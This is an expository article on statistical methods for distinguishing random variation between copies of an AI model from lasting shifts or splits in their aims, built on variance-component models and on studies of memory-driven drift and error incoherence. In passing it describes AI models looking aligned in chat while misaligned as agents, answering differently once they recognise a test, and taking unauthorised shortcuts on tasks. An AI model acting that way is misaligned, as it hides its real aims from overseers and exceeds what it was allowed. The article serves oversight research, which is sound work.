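# Telling random variation among AI instances from a shift in their shared aims

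## What can change when many instances share an aim

A large language model is a set of numerical parameters, called weights, that turns a text into a probability for each possible next piece of text. A company can run thousands of copies of the same weights at once. Each running copy, with its own context, memory or fine-tuning, is an instance. A population is the set of instances whose aims an observer compares, whether or not they communicate. An instance's aim is the outcome that its answers and actions tend to favour, which implies nothing about inner experience. Instances of one model often give different answers about their aims, and most of those differences mean very little. The statistical problem is to distinguish this random variation from a lasting difference between instances or a shift in the aims of the whole population.

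The problem becomes pressing when copies run for a long time, because copies that keep memories or receive separate weight updates may keep the same aims or develop different ones. This matters in any scenario where such copies hold power, since a united population would act as a bloc, whereas in a divided one some instances might obstruct or report the others. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that tests before release are not enough, because goals may spread among instances during deployment through shared context and, more speculatively, through memory stores and online training updates. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment*, explore the hypothesis that an aligned system will generally drift into misalignment after enough successive modifications, though they do not think it always holds.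 Spread between instances would first appear as a change in a minority of them, while separate modifications could change each copy's aims in a different way.

### Why copies with the same weights differ

The most familiar cause is sampling. A model usually picks each piece of text at random according to its probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Two answers to the same prompt can therefore differ when nothing else has changed. The wording of the prompt also matters. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, notes that even at temperature zero, where sampling noise largely disappears, changing the answer format or the order of examples can change the response.

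Context, the text already in front of the model, can have a longer-lasting effect. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a simulation in which an agent spent 15 steps maximising profit and then 10 steps with a new goal, minimising emissions. Some models switched and others kept pursuing the old goal, and the results differed widely between model families. An instance's own earlier output may be enough to change its later responses. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026), Zheng, Luo and Luu gave a private brief to each of several clones with identical weights and settings, then had them talk in pairs about a budget for 30 rounds. Their answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire shifted more than those of clones that had the same briefs but no conversation. But clones that spent the 30 rounds writing alone showed about three quarters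 of that extra shift, and the remaining difference between social and solitary clones was not statistically significant. Much of the extra shift therefore seems to come from having a long history of any kind.

Memory makes such differences last, because an instance rereads its stored notes in later sessions. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), every agent ran on the same engine and began in the same state without memories, so differences between agents could come only from what each one later wrote down and heard. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) swapped either the accumulated memories or the fixed persona descriptions of agents that ran on one model, then gave the agents personality tests. Across twenty pairs, either swap moved the recipient about 60% of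 the way toward its donor, and swapping memories had a slightly larger effect. All twenty pairs shared the same donor, which had a strongly authoritarian persona, so the figure may not hold for milder cases.

The content of the memory also matters. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compares the same model's tool calls with no memory, neutral memory and biased memory, and subtracts the rate of degraded calls under neutral memory from the rate under biased memory. This separates the effect of the notes' content from the effect of having notes at all. Biased memories raised the rate in every model, while neutral ones left it low. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) reports that stored user information has a comparable effect on written reasoning, with shifts of roughly 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations.

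Updating the weights of two copies separately makes them differ in a way that no change of prompt or memory removes. Once an operator fine-tunes the copies on different data, they are strictly speaking two models, and each keeps its changes in every new conversation. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice. Kaplan found that subtly harmful advice pushed them toward self-interested answers on unrelated questions far more than correct advice did.

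### The aim score and the measurement model

To compare instances, an observer needs an aim score, which is a number for how far an answer supports a stated aim, based on a fixed set of prompts and a fixed scoring rule. For example, Kaplan wrote 30 questions about human oversight, on whether a model would let its operator stop or modify it, and phrased each one six ways. An AI judge sorts the answers into acceptance, conditional acceptance and refusal, and only acceptance counts as aligned. Scoring acceptance 1 and the others 0 gives an aim score for each draw. The scale can also be graded. In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, Nasim and Fay (2026) had a separate model read each agent's written opinion and place it between −1 (full rejection of a claim) and +1 (full acceptance). The prompts and the rule must stay the same throughout, because a change in either would look like a change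 in the population.

Each score then has five parts:

score = population mean at time *t* + instance effect + prompt effect + instance-by-prompt effect + draw noise

In symbols, for instance *i*, prompt *p* and draw *r* at time *t*:

Y(i, p, r, t) = μ(t) + a(i, t) + b(p) + c(i, p, t) + e(i, p, r, t)

The mean μ(t) is the average over all instances, prompts and draws. The instance effect a(i, t) is how far one copy's true score lies above or below that mean. The prompt effect b(p) reflects the fact that some prompts draw agreement from every copy. The interaction c(i, p, t) is for cases where one copy reacts unusually to one prompt, perhaps because its memory holds something relevant. The noise e is the variation that remains when the observer gives the same copy the same prompt again. The effects and the noise each average to zero. This breakdown comes from educational testing, where it is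 applied to pupils and exam questions instead of instances and prompts, and Stanford AIMS Lab uses it for AI models.

If the effects are independent, their variances add:

V(score) = V(instance) + V(prompt) + V(interaction) + V(draw)

Each term on the right is a variance component, the part of the total variance due to one source. V(instance) is the between-instance variance: the variance of the instances' true aim scores, after the removal of sampling and prompt noise. It is not the spread that an observer sees on comparing raw averages. If every instance answers the same *P* prompts *R* times each, the prompt effects cancel from the comparison, but the variance of the instances' averages still comes to

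V(instance) + V(interaction)/P + V(draw)/(PR)

Identical copies can look different when *P* and *R* are small. Suppose each of two copies supports an aim in 90% of its answers, whatever the prompt, and answers each of 20 prompts once. The standard error of each copy's average is √(0.9 × 0.1/20), or about 0.07. In roughly one comparison in twenty, the two averages will differ by more than 0.19 by chance.

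Asking each question only once creates a second difficulty, because no calculation can then tell whether an odd answer reflects a lasting quirk of that copy on that prompt or just an unlucky draw. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on benchmarks scored by an AI judge, makes the same point about single-run designs and uses three runs for each combination. Its statistical model also has separate terms for the judge. If the judge's leniency stays constant, it cancels out when scores are compared over time, which is another reason to keep the scoring rule fixed. Researchers can estimate the noise components by questioning one unchanged model repeatedly.

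A yes-or-no score that equals 1 with probability *s* has a draw variance of s(1 − s), so the variance depends on the mean. When every copy in a population moves from 0.95 to 0.75, the draw variance rises from about 0.05 to about 0.19, and the answers look much noisier even though the copies have all moved by the same amount. An observer who sees more disagreement among answers should check the mean before concluding that the copies have diverged from one another.

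The level above all of these is the replicate population, a second population that starts from the same conditions as the first and runs independently of it. Instances that talk to each other share a history, so their scores may rise or fall together, and the model needs a further term, g(k, t), for effects specific to population *k* at time *t*. Zheng and colleagues therefore counted each run of eight clones as one observation, and estimated that treating the eight as independent would overstate the effective sample size by a factor of up to 1.91. In some of their conditions the clones' scores were not positively correlated, so the size of the error varies and researchers cannot know it in advance. Alisch and colleagues ran a world of fifty agents ten times from the same starting state. Of the 37 quantities measured, 32 were stable across runs and five were not, and a single run would not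 have shown which.

Whether an observer needs replicate populations depends on the claim. The observer can measure one deployed population repeatedly to show that its mean aim score fell between March and June. To show that conversation among copies causes such a fall, the observer needs to compare several populations whose copies converse with several whose copies don't.

### Four patterns of change

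Noise can increase by itself, for instance because an operator raises the temperature. Answers then scatter more around the same true scores, and neither the population mean nor the between-instance variance changes. (Real settings are rarely so tidy, since temperature can also shift the average answer.)

A population shift is a change over time in the mean aim score. The shift is coherent when nearly all instances move in the same direction by similar amounts, so the mean changes while the variance between instances stays about the same. An update to the weights that all instances share might cause a coherent shift.

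A minority of copies may move while the rest stay put, as could happen if a few read the same misleading notes. The mean then shifts only slightly, and the variance rises. The population may also split, with some copies moving up the scale and others down. If the two groups are equal in size and move equally far, the mean does not change, so an observer who tracks only the mean will miss the split.

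| Pattern | Change in the mean | Change in between-instance variance |
|---|---|---|
| More noise only | none | none (draw variance rises) |
| Coherent shift, all instances move by D | D | none |
| A share q moves by D | qD | + q(1 − q)D² |
| Half move up by D, half move down by D | none | + D² |

A short derivation gives the third row, and the second and fourth follow from it. Let *a* be an instance's true score before the change, and let *m* equal 1 if the instance moves and 0 if it does not. Its score afterwards is a + Dm. Since a share *q* of the instances has m = 1, the average of *m* is *q*, and the population mean moves by qD. Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so the average of m² is also *q*, and the variance of *m* is q − q², or q(1 − q). Multiplying *m* by *D* multiplies its variance by D². If the instances that move are no different at the start from those that stay, the old and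 new variances simply add:

new between-instance variance = old between-instance variance + q(1 − q)D²

When every instance moves by *D*, q = 1 and the added variance, q(1 − q)D², is zero. The mean moves by the full *D*, but the variance doesn't change, however large *D* is. For a given *D*, the added variance peaks at D²/4, when exactly half the population moves. If half the population moves up by *D* and the other half moves down by *D*, the added variance is D². This is equivalent to moving the whole population down by *D*, which adds no variance, and then moving half of it up by 2D, which adds ¼ × (2D)² = D².

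If a tenth of the instances in a population drop by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, the mean falls by 0.04 and the variance rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.16, or 0.0144. If all the instances had dropped by 0.04, the mean would have fallen by the same amount, but the variance would not have changed. We can therefore use the fall in the mean, *M*, and the rise in variance, *W*, to calculate the fraction of instances that dropped, q = M²/(M² + W), and the size of their drop, D = (M² + W)/M. For these figures, q is 0.1 and D is 0.40.

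That backward step holds only if the instances divide into movers and non-movers. If the movers travel different distances, with variance s² around an average of *D*, the between-instance variance rises by a further qs². This adds variance even at q = 1, which is why the definition of a coherent shift requires instances to move by similar amounts as well as in the same direction. Movement by all the instances, over a continuous range of distances, can produce the same mean and variance as a distinct shift by a few of them. Starting position can matter too. If instances far from the mean tend to move toward it, the variance falls. Nasim and Fay saw such a fall in simulated discussions without outside campaigns, whichever way the mean moved.

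Fragmentation is therefore growth in between-instance variance that lasts and separates instances into distinguishable groups. To detect it, an observer has to measure the same instances again later to see whether they stay in the same group. The observer also has to examine the shape of the distribution, using separate tests for groups.

Direction and spread also need to be reported separately. Zheng and colleagues measured drift mainly by absolute changes, which grow both when clones move together and when they scatter, so they also published signed changes. In one of their two scenarios, conversation raised extraversion and neuroticism scores in all eight runs. In the other, the clearest changes were decreases in agreeableness and openness. The absolute drift was almost the same in both, at about 0.92 points summed over five traits.

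### What an aim score cannot show

An aim score records an instance's answers under test, and the aim it states may differ from the one it pursues. Asking the model to describe itself does not solve this problem because, as Kaplan points out, the same parameters produce both the description and whatever has changed. He also describes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training on chat-style prompts made a misaligned model look aligned in chat, though it remained misaligned on tasks where it acted as an agent. In Kaplan's own tests of a model that reasons before it answers, most of the effect of harmful fine-tuning stayed hidden until he switched the reasoning off. Scores from two populations are therefore comparable only if both were tested under the same settings. Scoring actions helps somewhat. The checks in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* apply fixed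 rules to the parameters of a tool call and do not depend on the model's description of its purpose.

An instance may also answer differently when it recognises a test. Kaplan found that his most test-like questions showed no less drift than the others, but he could not rule the problem out. In the measurement model, an effect of recognition that is equal for all answers at all times becomes part of the mean and cancels out of comparisons over time, but a changing effect does not. If every copy begins to recognise the questions, the result resembles a coherent shift. If only the copies with memories of earlier tests begin to recognise them, it resembles a split. Copies that all give the same guarded answer will show almost no between-instance variance, even if they pursue different aims elsewhere.

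## One unchanged model asked the same questions many times

Before treating a difference between copies as real, an observer needs to know how much the answers of a single unchanged model vary. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, measured this for gpt-4o-mini, hosted by OpenAI, and llama3.1-8b, an open model run on one local processor. The prompts ranged from loose requests for advice to translations with strict rules, and each ran 20 or 30 times at temperatures of 0.0 and 0.7. Nicholson either kept the wording identical or replaced some words with synonyms, and divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs.

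| Model | Temperature | Distinct answers per run, identical prompt | Distinct answers per run, reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.0 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| llama3.1-8b | 0.0 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.7 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| llama3.1-8b | 0.7 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A value of 0.24 means about seven distinct texts in 30 runs. Rewording more than doubled the number of distinct texts at temperature 0. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new text even without rewording, so this measure could not show the effect of rewording.

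These figures measure wording, so they can differ for two answers that both accept shutdown and would have the same aim score. Nicholson notes that lexical measures overstate variation in this way and can also miss subtle changes of meaning. But scored answers vary too. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (2025) reports that accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs when five models were run ten times on eight tasks, even with settings that should have made the output repeatable.

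### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers

At temperature 0, a model picks the most probable piece of text at each step instead of choosing at random. Identical arithmetic would always lead to the same choice, but computers round their results, so the total of several numbers can depend on the order in which they are added. For example, standard double-precision arithmetic gives 0.6000000000000001 for (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3, but 0.6 for 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3).

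A company's server usually processes requests from many users together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added. If two candidate words are almost equally probable, the resulting tiny difference in rounding can reverse their ranking. Each later word depends on the earlier ones, so an early reversal may produce a quite different answer. Nicholson also lists hardware faults and misconfigured software as possible causes. The local model in that study processed one request at a time with fixed random seeds, yet its answers still varied a little, and the study's design left the cause unknown. Engineers can enforce repeatable output, but this takes significant extra computation, according to ICLR Blogposts' *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models*.

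Even if temperature 0 made a model's answers perfectly repeatable, it would hide the model's uncertainty without removing it, as Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Suppose a model has a probability of 0.51 of accepting shutdown and 0.49 of refusing, and that the first word determines its answer. At temperature 0 it always accepts. If a small update reverses the two probabilities, the model will always refuse, and its aim score will drop from 1 to 0. Repeated draws at temperature 1 would show the true change, a fall in the probability of accepting from 0.51 to 0.49.

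### Where the variance comes from

*Where Does the Noise Come From?* (Żatuchin, 2026) separated several sources of variation in one experiment. Three models answered questions about 20 companies in eight languages, with 15 prompts for each combination, and a classifier scored each answer's sentiment toward the company from −1 to +1. Three of the prompts ran about five times per combination, and only their 7,173 answers, out of 12,933 usable ones, can show how much a score varies when exactly the same prompt is repeated.

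Differences between answers to exactly the same question accounted for 34.8% of the variance in this subset, at a temperature of only 0.3. Another 29.6% came from how particular companies fared in particular contexts, such as a specific combination of language, model and prompt. In the full set of answers, the language of the question accounted for 26.5% of the variance and the company itself for only 1.5%. The company is the object of measurement here, as an instance is in the measurement model, so a single answer gave almost no information about it. Changing the language affected how the companies compared with one another, but changing the model or the wording hardly did.

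These percentages are rough. About 92% of the answers scored exactly neutral, so a small minority produced nearly all the variance. The original version of the paper also gives no confidence intervals.

Messing examined evaluations in which other models act as judges. One evaluation used 141 items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, each consisting of a prompt and a model's response. Three judge models rated the items under five wordings of the instructions, with eight repetitions. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the final average, differences between items for 20.8%, disagreement between judges about particular items for 16.7%, and judges' different reactions to the wording for 12.4%. Wording alone and exact repetition each contributed less than 0.5%.

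Repetition looks far less important here than in Żatuchin's study partly because Messing's percentages describe the variance of an average over thousands of ratings, and averaging cancels out most of the repetition noise. Żatuchin's percentages describe the variance of a single answer.

The size of the prompt component depends heavily on which wordings a researcher includes. Messing also tested models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, where average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, and the prompt terms contributed 2.7% of the variance. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the length limit cut off many responses. Messing excluded this wording, but counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt share to 70%. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), two models rewrote the same 1,000 complaints in 36 personas, and differences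 between the models accounted for 47.1% of the variance in scores within a complaint. An observer therefore needs to measure prompt variance on the prompts used in the aim test, since an estimate from another study may not apply.

### Estimating the components from repeated answers

Żatuchin and Messing use generalizability theory, the method from educational testing that the measurement model is based on. A researcher first estimates how much variance each source contributes, then calculates how reliable a test would be with different numbers of questions, judges or repetitions. Analysis of variance is the simplest way to estimate each source's contribution.

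Suppose *I* instances each answer the same *P* prompts *R* times. The researcher computes an average for every instance, every prompt, and every pairing of an instance with a prompt. From these come four mean squares. A mean square is a sum of squared differences divided by the number of differences that can vary independently. For instances, it is

MS(instance) = PR × Σ(instance average − overall average)² / (I − 1)

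The measurement model predicts the average value of each mean square over many repetitions of the experiment:

| Mean square | What it compares | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| MS(draw) | each answer with the average for its own instance and prompt | V(draw) |
| MS(interaction) | the average for each pairing with the value expected from the instance and prompt averages | V(draw) + R × V(interaction) |
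| MS(prompt) | prompt averages with the overall average | V(draw) + R × V(interaction) + IR × V(prompt) |
| MS(instance) | instance averages with the overall average | V(draw) + R × V(interaction) + PR × V(instance) |

Subtracting one line from another isolates each component. Take 10 instances, 20 prompts and 5 draws, and suppose that the four mean squares are 0.10, 0.20, 2.20 and 1.20, in the order of the table. Then:

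- V(draw) = 0.10
- V(interaction) = (0.20 − 0.10)/5 = 0.02
- V(prompt) = (2.20 − 0.20)/(10 × 5) = 0.04
- V(instance) = (1.20 − 0.20)/(20 × 5) = 0.01

The variance of the ten raw instance averages is 1.20/100, or 0.012. About a sixth of the observed spread between copies is therefore noise, even after 100 answers each. Stanford AIMS Lab describes this approach as requiring the least computation of the three methods it covers but also as the crudest, because it uses only simple summaries of the data.

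If the instances are identical, MS(instance) and MS(interaction) have the same expected value. In roughly half of all experiments, MS(instance) will be the smaller of the two by chance, and the estimated V(instance) will be negative. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* follows the common practice of setting negative estimates to zero, which mattered little there because its only negative estimate was about −0.00000001. For identical copies, the practice can mislead because the average of many such estimates would be above zero, although the true variance is zero.

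These formulas assume that every cell has the same number of answers. Żatuchin and Messing instead used restricted maximum likelihood, a fitting method that also works when the numbers differ.

### A hierarchical Bayesian model

Analysis of variance treats a score of 0 or 1 like any other number, whereas a hierarchical Bayesian model can take into account that the score stands for a yes or a no. *HiBayES*, a statistical package from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, fits models of this kind and could be applied to aim scores.

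1. Let s(i, p) be the probability that instance *i* supports the aim on prompt *p*. The number of supporting answers in *R* draws then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *R* tosses of a biased coin.
2. Convert the probability to log-odds, log(s/(1 − s)), which can take any value, and write it as the sum of an overall level, an instance effect, a prompt effect and an interaction.
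3. Treat the instance effects as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and unknown standard deviation σ, and give the prompt effects and the interactions their own distributions.
4. State a prior for the overall level and for each standard deviation, that is, how plausible each value seemed before the data.
5. Combine the priors with the answers to get a posterior distribution, which shows how plausible each value is afterwards. Software usually approximates it with thousands of simulated parameter values.

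The output includes a range of plausible values for σ, which can't be negative. An instance with few answers gets an estimate closer to the population average than its raw score, because a few answers are weak evidence. Since σ describes log-odds, it has to be converted to a variance in probabilities before it can be compared with the variances above. The same σ produces a smaller variance in probabilities when nearly every copy supports the aim than when support is near 50%.

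In one comparison of two language models, the AI Security Institute found no meaningful difference where conventional t-tests reported significant ones. This does not prove the t-tests wrong, because nobody knew the true difference. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that, on an agent benchmark, the estimated effect of reasoning effort was four times less sensitive to the amount of data under hierarchical models than under a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of answers. The paper promotes the HiBayES package, so an independent comparison would carry more weight. With a handful of instances, the prior can strongly influence the estimate of σ, so the observer should check whether another reasonable prior changes the conclusion.

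### The same failure rate in two different populations

Imagine two populations in which 10% of all answers oppose a stated aim. In population A, every instance fails this way 10% of the time, independently on each draw. In population B, 10% of instances always fail and the others never do. With one draw per instance, the two are indistinguishable, since each instance has a 10% chance of showing a failure and no statistic can recover what lies behind it. A second draw separates them:

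| Result of two draws | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% | 10% |
| Exactly one fails | 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% | 0% |
| Neither fails | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | 90% |

Among 100 instances, we expect one double failure in A and ten in B. The chance of ten or more in A is below one in a million.

The intraclass correlation *r* expresses this difference as a number. It is the share of the variance that lies between groups of answers, where each group here consists of the draws from one instance:

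r = V(between instances) / [V(between instances) + V(within instances)]

It also equals the correlation between two draws from the same instance. If the overall failure rate is *f*, then

P(both draws fail) = f² + r × f(1 − f)

Population A has r = 0 and population B has r = 1. The term r × f(1 − f) is the between-instance variance, so two draws per instance are enough to estimate it. It is 0.01 − 0.01 = 0 in A and 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09 in B.

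Correlated draws carry less information than independent ones. Let σ² now stand for the variance of one draw. The variance of the sum of *n* draws from one instance contains *n* variances of size σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of size rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

The term in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which the correlation inflates the variance. With 100 instances, ten draws each and *r* = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 1,000 answers are equivalent to about 270 independent ones. In population B the design effect is 10, so 1,000 answers are equivalent to only 100. The formula also applies to instances that share a conversation. For the groups of eight clones that Zheng and colleagues studied, a design effect of 1.91 corresponds to an *r* of 0.13.

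Real populations probably lie between A and B. The beta-binomial model covers this range by giving each instance its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution, which is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Besides the mean *f*, the distribution has a concentration κ. A large κ puts all instances close to *f*, as in A, while a κ near zero puts them near 0 or 1, as in B. The intraclass correlation is r = 1/(κ + 1), and the number of failures in *n* draws has variance

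n × f(1 − f) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

Without the last factor, this is the binomial variance of independent draws. Overdispersion is variance above that level, and in this model the design effect measures its size.

Overdispersion is common in tests of AI agents. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek found that a beta-binomial model fitted repeated results markedly better on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and on Toolathlon, a set of agent tasks. The ranking of the agents hardly changed, but standard methods had substantially underestimated the uncertainty. The AI Security Institute also found that a beta-binomial model fitted better on GAIA, an agent benchmark where models solved some tasks every time and others never. Overdispersion has many possible causes, so although results in these studies varied more than independent draws would, this is not evidence that copies of a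 model have different aims.

Two draws per instance also cannot show whether a population contains distinct groups. With f = 0.10 and κ = 9, the beta-binomial model predicts double failures in 1.9% of instances. A population in which 53% of instances fail 19% of the time and the rest never fail would give the same result. With a third draw, the predictions differ slightly. Triple failures occur in 0.50% of instances under the beta-binomial model and 0.36% in the divided population, but detecting that difference would take thousands of instances.

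The same reasoning applies to repeated attempts at a task. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on a benchmark of 648 office-style tasks, each with a tempting but unauthorised shortcut. Fixed rules flagged every run in which the agent took the shortcut. The paper's persistence ratio is the share of tasks with at least one violation divided by the share of runs with a violation. With a 10% violation rate and two runs per task, the ratio is 0.19/0.10 = 1.9 if violations occur independently, and 1 if the same tasks lead to violations in both runs. The inverse of the ratio is the violation rate among tasks with at least one violation, which is 53% in the first case and 100% in the second.

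Cao and colleagues conclude that violations are persistent. They also report that each model's overall violation rate was stable, with a standard deviation below 0.02 between runs, but this is weaker evidence of persistence than it appears. If violations occurred independently at random on each of 648 tasks, the standard deviation of the overall rate would be at most √(0.25/648), or 0.0196. The rate could therefore be just as stable even if violations occurred on different tasks in every run. Finding persistence requires comparing results task by task. This persistence also differs from population B in that it belongs to particular tasks and does not show that some copies of a model are more prone to violations than others.

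### Crossed designs and errors that all instances share

Two factors are crossed when each level of one appears with each level of the other. *Fisher Scoring for crossed factor Linear Mixed Models* (2021) uses the example of exam scores in a school where many students have several teachers and every teacher has many students. This overlap lets a researcher separate the students' contribution from the teachers'. If each teacher taught a single student, the design would be nested, and nobody could tell whether a high score reflected a gifted student or a good teacher. In an aim test, instances and prompts are crossed if every instance answers every prompt. Draws are always nested within a pairing of instance and prompt, because the third draw from one instance does not correspond to the third draw from another.

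The difference matters for the example of the two populations. Suppose all instances are identical and always fail on the same 10% of prompts. If each instance receives its own randomly chosen prompt and answers it twice, 10% of instances will fail both times, as in population B. Giving every instance the same two prompts reveals that the failures depend on the prompt, because any prompt that one instance fails, they all fail.

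Crossing has a cost when the observer wants the level of the population's aim score. For *I* instances, *P* shared prompts and *R* draws, the variance of the overall average is

V(instance)/I + V(prompt)/P + V(interaction)/(IP) + V(draw)/(IPR)

The second term does not contain *I*. If the chosen prompts happen to draw unusually high agreement, they draw it from every instance, and testing more instances repeats the error. With the components from the worked example and 20 prompts, V(prompt)/P is 0.04/20, or 0.002, which alone gives a standard error of about 0.045. With ten instances and five draws per prompt, the total standard error is 0.057. With a thousand instances, it falls only to 0.045, despite 100,000 answers. An observer who treated those answers as independent would report a standard error of 0.0013, too small by a factor of about 34.

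Messing demonstrated the consequence on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of model answers. The target value was the average over the experiment's three judges and five prompt wordings. A standard 95% confidence interval based on one judge and one wording should contain that value 95% of the time. It performed reasonably with 100 matches, but with 2,000 it contained the target only 78% of the time. The extra matches narrowed the interval around an average that the choice of judge and wording had shifted away from the target. The 78% figure therefore reflects the error from relying on one judge and wording, not the distance from human opinion.

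If each instance had its own prompts, the prompt term would fall to V(prompt)/(IP), so adding instances would reduce it. But differences between prompts would then add V(prompt)/P to the variance of the instance averages, making identical copies look more different. An observer comparing copies should therefore give them all the same prompts, and add prompts to estimate the population's level more precisely. In comparisons over time, the effects of fixed prompts cancel only if they stay constant. If an update changes how every copy interprets one prompt, the error is again common to all instances, and only a larger set of prompts can reduce it.

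## The "Hot Mess" study of systematic and random error

When a question has a correct answer, sampling an unchanged model repeatedly shows whether it keeps making the same mistake or makes mistakes only some of the time. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) noted that fears about misaligned AI usually assume a system that consistently pursues one wrong goal. He argued that humans, though intelligent, often act inconsistently and undermine their own aims, and that very capable AI systems might do the same. He and his co-authors later tested this idea on language models in *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which measured how much of a model's error is systematic and how much is random.

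### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Suppose a model's answer to a question is a number X that varies from draw to draw around an average X̄, and the correct value is T. Then

average of (T − X)² = (T − X̄)² + average of (X − X̄)²

The first term on the right is the squared bias, which measures how far the average answer is from the target. The second is the variance, which measures how much individual answers scatter around their average. The two add without a cross term because deviations from an average cancel out.

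Statisticians usually apply this formula to a model that they retrain many times. Hägele and colleagues kept each trained model fixed, so the variation came from random sampling and, in some tests, from changing the worked examples in front of the question. Their main measure is the share of error that is due to variance:

error-incoherence = variance summed over all questions / error summed over all questions

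At 0, the model never departs from its average answer, so all its errors are systematic. At 1, the average answer is always correct and every error is a departure from it. The measure describes the proportion of each kind of error, not the total amount.

For multiple-choice questions, the paper mainly uses a version based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q), a measure of how far a probability distribution Q is from another distribution P. Each draw gives a probability to every option, and its error is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct one. Then

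average error = D(T‖X̄) + average of D(X̄‖X)

Here T puts all its probability on the correct option. X̄ is the geometric mean of each option's probabilities across draws, rescaled so that the options add up to 1.

In an example with two options and two draws, the correct option gets probability 0.8 in one draw and 0.2 in the other. The geometric mean is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4 for both options, which rescales to 0.5 each. The bias term is −log 0.5, or 0.69. The variance term is minus the logarithm of the sum of the two means before rescaling, −log 0.8, or 0.22. The total error, summed before rounding, is 0.92, so error-incoherence is 0.22/0.92, or about 0.24.

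### Reasoning length, difficulty and size

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, which were current in summer 2025. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a function.

| Task | Target | Source of variation |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), multiple choice | correct option | 10 sets of worked examples with 3 draws each |
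| SWE-bench Verified, 500 software repairs | passing every unit test | 30 runs |
| Safety questions, for example on accepting changes to one's training | answer with the desired safety property | 30 draws |
| Imitating an optimiser | lowest point of the function | 4,096 starting points |

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them or, in the software task, by how many actions the models took. Error-incoherence rose with length for every model and task. But models reason longer about harder questions, so length might only reflect difficulty. To check this, they split the answers to each question at that question's median length. The longer half was about as accurate as the shorter half, but its errors were considerably more incoherent.

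This split controls for difficulty but does not show that long reasoning causes the scatter. On some questions, a short argument may support only one answer, while a long one can support several. Longer answers would then vary more regardless of which model wrote them. However, using the models' settings to ask for more reasoning slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

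The results for model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy MMLU questions but tended to rise on the hardest, because variance shrank more slowly than bias. The authors call this rise noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 did not. Bias also fell faster than variance among the optimiser models, which ranged from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters. These models always chose the most probable output, so their variance reflects different starting points rather than random sampling.

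The paper also includes Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 survey. Four people listed 60 entities (AI models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions). Five others ranked them by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to rank as less coherent. The survey is weak evidence about how AI systems fail, because it had only eleven raters and "intelligence" and "coherence" are loose terms. In a later summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and coherence as inconsistent and the result for long tasks as their most robust.

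The researchers drew 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same.

### Why a reliable model can score as maximally incoherent

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, object that the Kullback-Leibler version behaves strangely when each draw is a single choice. The "Hot Mess" study used this format for its results on model size in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. Each draw puts probability 1 on one option and 0 on the others. Because −log 0 is infinite, the code replaces each 0 with about 10⁻¹², so a wrong answer gets an error of −log 10⁻¹², or about 27.6.

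Suppose a model answers a three-option question nine times and is right eight times.

1. One answer in nine is wrong, so the average error is 27.6/9, or 3.07.
2. The correct option has probability 1 in eight draws and 10⁻¹² in one, which gives a geometric mean of about 0.05.
3. The wrong option has probability 10⁻¹² in eight draws and 1 in one, which gives about 2 × 10⁻¹¹.
4. After rescaling, almost all the probability is on the correct option, so the bias term is practically zero.
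5. The variance term must therefore account for the whole 3.07, and error-incoherence is 1.

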